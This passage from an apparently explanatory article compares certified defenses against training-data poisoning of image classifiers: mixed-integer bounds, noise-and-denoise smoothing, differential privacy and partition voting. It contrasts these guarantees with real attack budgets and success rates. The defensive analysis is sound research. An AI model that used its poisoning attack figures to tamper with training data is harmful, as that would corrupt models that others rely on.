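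$$x_i-\varepsilon s_i\le \tilde x_i\le x_i+\varepsilon s_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\le P$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the version used in training. Further equations describe the network's outputs, gradients and parameter updates at every step. Because all of these refer to the same altered dataset, the method avoids the inconsistent combinations that widened the limits in the two-point example.

A solver then computes lower and upper bounds on the worst-case damage. Each attack it finds can raise the lower bound, and each proof that rules out part of the search space lowers the upper bound. When the two bounds meet, the solver has found the best possible attack and the exact guarantee. If it runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid but incomplete certificate.

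The experiments all used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. For a synthetic set of 100 points, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only if the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. Faster methods could not certify anything on these small datasets. The three attacks that Sosnin and colleagues describe change labels or replace whole examples to raise the overall error or training loss. The equations also cover small changes to correctly labelled inputs and attacks on one prediction, but the experiments did not include either.

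### Adding noise to the training images and removing it

Randomized smoothing can also use noise in the pixels instead of the labels. Hong and colleagues add random noise to all the training images, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to recover pictures from noise), and train a classifier on the cleaned images. They repeat this with new noise and take a vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and a share $p$ of the classifiers agree, the vote is certified against any change to the training set with a total size of at most

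$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Since $p$ comes from a finite sample of classifiers, Hong and colleagues use a cautious estimate of it, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

The guarantee is very small because its limit applies to the total change across every pixel of every training image. With σ = 0.25 and 99% agreement, the limit is 0.58. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in one CIFAR-10 picture by 2 grey levels gives a straight-line distance of 0.43, which is within the limit. A change of 16 levels gives 3.5 for one picture and 78 for 500 pictures, more than 130 times the limit. Levine and Feizi describe an earlier smoothing method with the same weakness. Its largest certificate for 13,007 handwritten digits allowed a total change equivalent to two pixels.

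To calculate their certificates, Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 networks, which took 1.7 days of GPU time. But training on denoised images even once weakened existing attacks. With a frozen feature extractor and ε = 16, the lowest noise level reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to zero and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. For networks trained from scratch, it reduced gradient matching's success rate from 65% to 9% and accuracy from 92.3% to 86.5%. These attacks were not designed to survive denoising, and the certificate doesn't cover changes of this size.

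Hong and colleagues point out that the best attacks on test images come close to the certified limits, while poisoning attacks fail even where nothing can be certified. They conclude that either the attacks could be stronger or the certified limits are too low.

They also suggest starting each network with a few epochs on the original, possibly poisoned images to improve accuracy, and claim that the guarantee still holds. That seems wrong, because the proof requires every effect of the training images to pass through the random noise, and their effect during those first epochs would bypass it.

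### Why the privacy guarantee weakens so quickly

Differentially private training, which costs a lot of accuracy, comes with a guarantee about its random outcomes. If datasets $A$ and $B$ differ in one example, any outcome $S$ satisfies

$$\Pr[S\mid A]\le e^{\rho}\,\Pr[S\mid B]+\delta$$

The privacy loss $\rho$ limits how much one example can multiply the probability of an outcome, and $\delta$ allows for a small additional probability. For poisoning, the relevant outcome is that the trained model gives the target image the attacker's chosen wrong label.

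To cover $P$ altered images, change them one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. With $\delta=0$, the factors multiply:

$$\Pr[S\mid \text{poisoned}]\le e^{\rho P}\,\Pr[S\mid \text{clean}]$$

With a privacy loss of 1, ten altered images could raise the probability of the wrong label by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If clean training produces the wrong label in 0.1% of runs, one altered image could raise this to at most 0.27%, and five could raise it to at most 15%. With seven, the limit exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee. Keeping the factor at $e$ for 500 images would require a privacy loss of 0.002, and therefore far more noise.

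The additional probability $\delta$ also grows with the number of altered images. Hong and colleagues tested private training with a privacy loss of 1 and $\delta=0.05$. Even if clean training never produced the wrong label, the limit on the attack's success probability would be 5% for one altered image and 56% for three, and it would exceed 100% for four. Yet gradient matching with 500 altered images succeeded only 4% of the time in their experiment, where the model's test accuracy was 76%. A weak guarantee therefore does not imply that an attack will work. However, *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) describes attacks on simpler private models, which became vulnerable once the attacker could poison enough examples.

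### Certified budgets compared with real attacks

The budgets of the attacks are much larger than most of the certified ones. Gradient matching normally alters 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by 8 or 16 grey levels, and Infusion altered 100 of 45,000. The guarantees cover the following:

| Method | Model and data | Largest attack covered |
|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | 50 networks, CIFAR-10 | 4 images edited in any way, for half of the test images |
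| Noise and denoising | Many networks, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, 99% agreement | 1 image changed by about 2 grey levels |
| Differential privacy | Privacy loss 1, δ = 0, wrong label in 0.1% of clean runs | 6 images edited in any way, with the attack's chance of success limited to 40% |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Last layer only, two classes of retinal scan | Nearly 500 of 6,000 images per batch, ε about 5, before retraining loses its certified benefit |
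| Mixed-integer programming | Linear classifier, 100 points | 5 flipped labels, solved exactly |

The CIFAR-10 guarantees cover only attacks with very few poison images. Koh and Liang's attack on a dog-and-fish model altered one image. Partition voting can cover that number, though none of these papers certified that model against altered images. The ten-image version of the attack would count as 20 changes, two per image.

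Partition voting and differential privacy treat a change of half a grey level like the replacement of the whole image, so their guarantees are no stronger against invisible edits. The other three methods benefit from a small perturbation bound. In Abstract Gradient Training, a smaller ε gives narrower parameter limits, while arbitrary replacements always give wider ones and require the defender to cap each image's gradient. Arbitrary replacements also make the mixed-integer problem harder to solve.

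For deep networks, the benefit is smaller than the size of the pixel changes suggests, because the lower layers can amplify those changes, as they did in the 2017 attack. Sosnin and colleagues limited this amplification by training the lower layers to resist small pixel changes, then freezing those layers. None of the five methods has certified a deep network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 against 500 altered images, even with changes limited to 8 grey levels per pixel.
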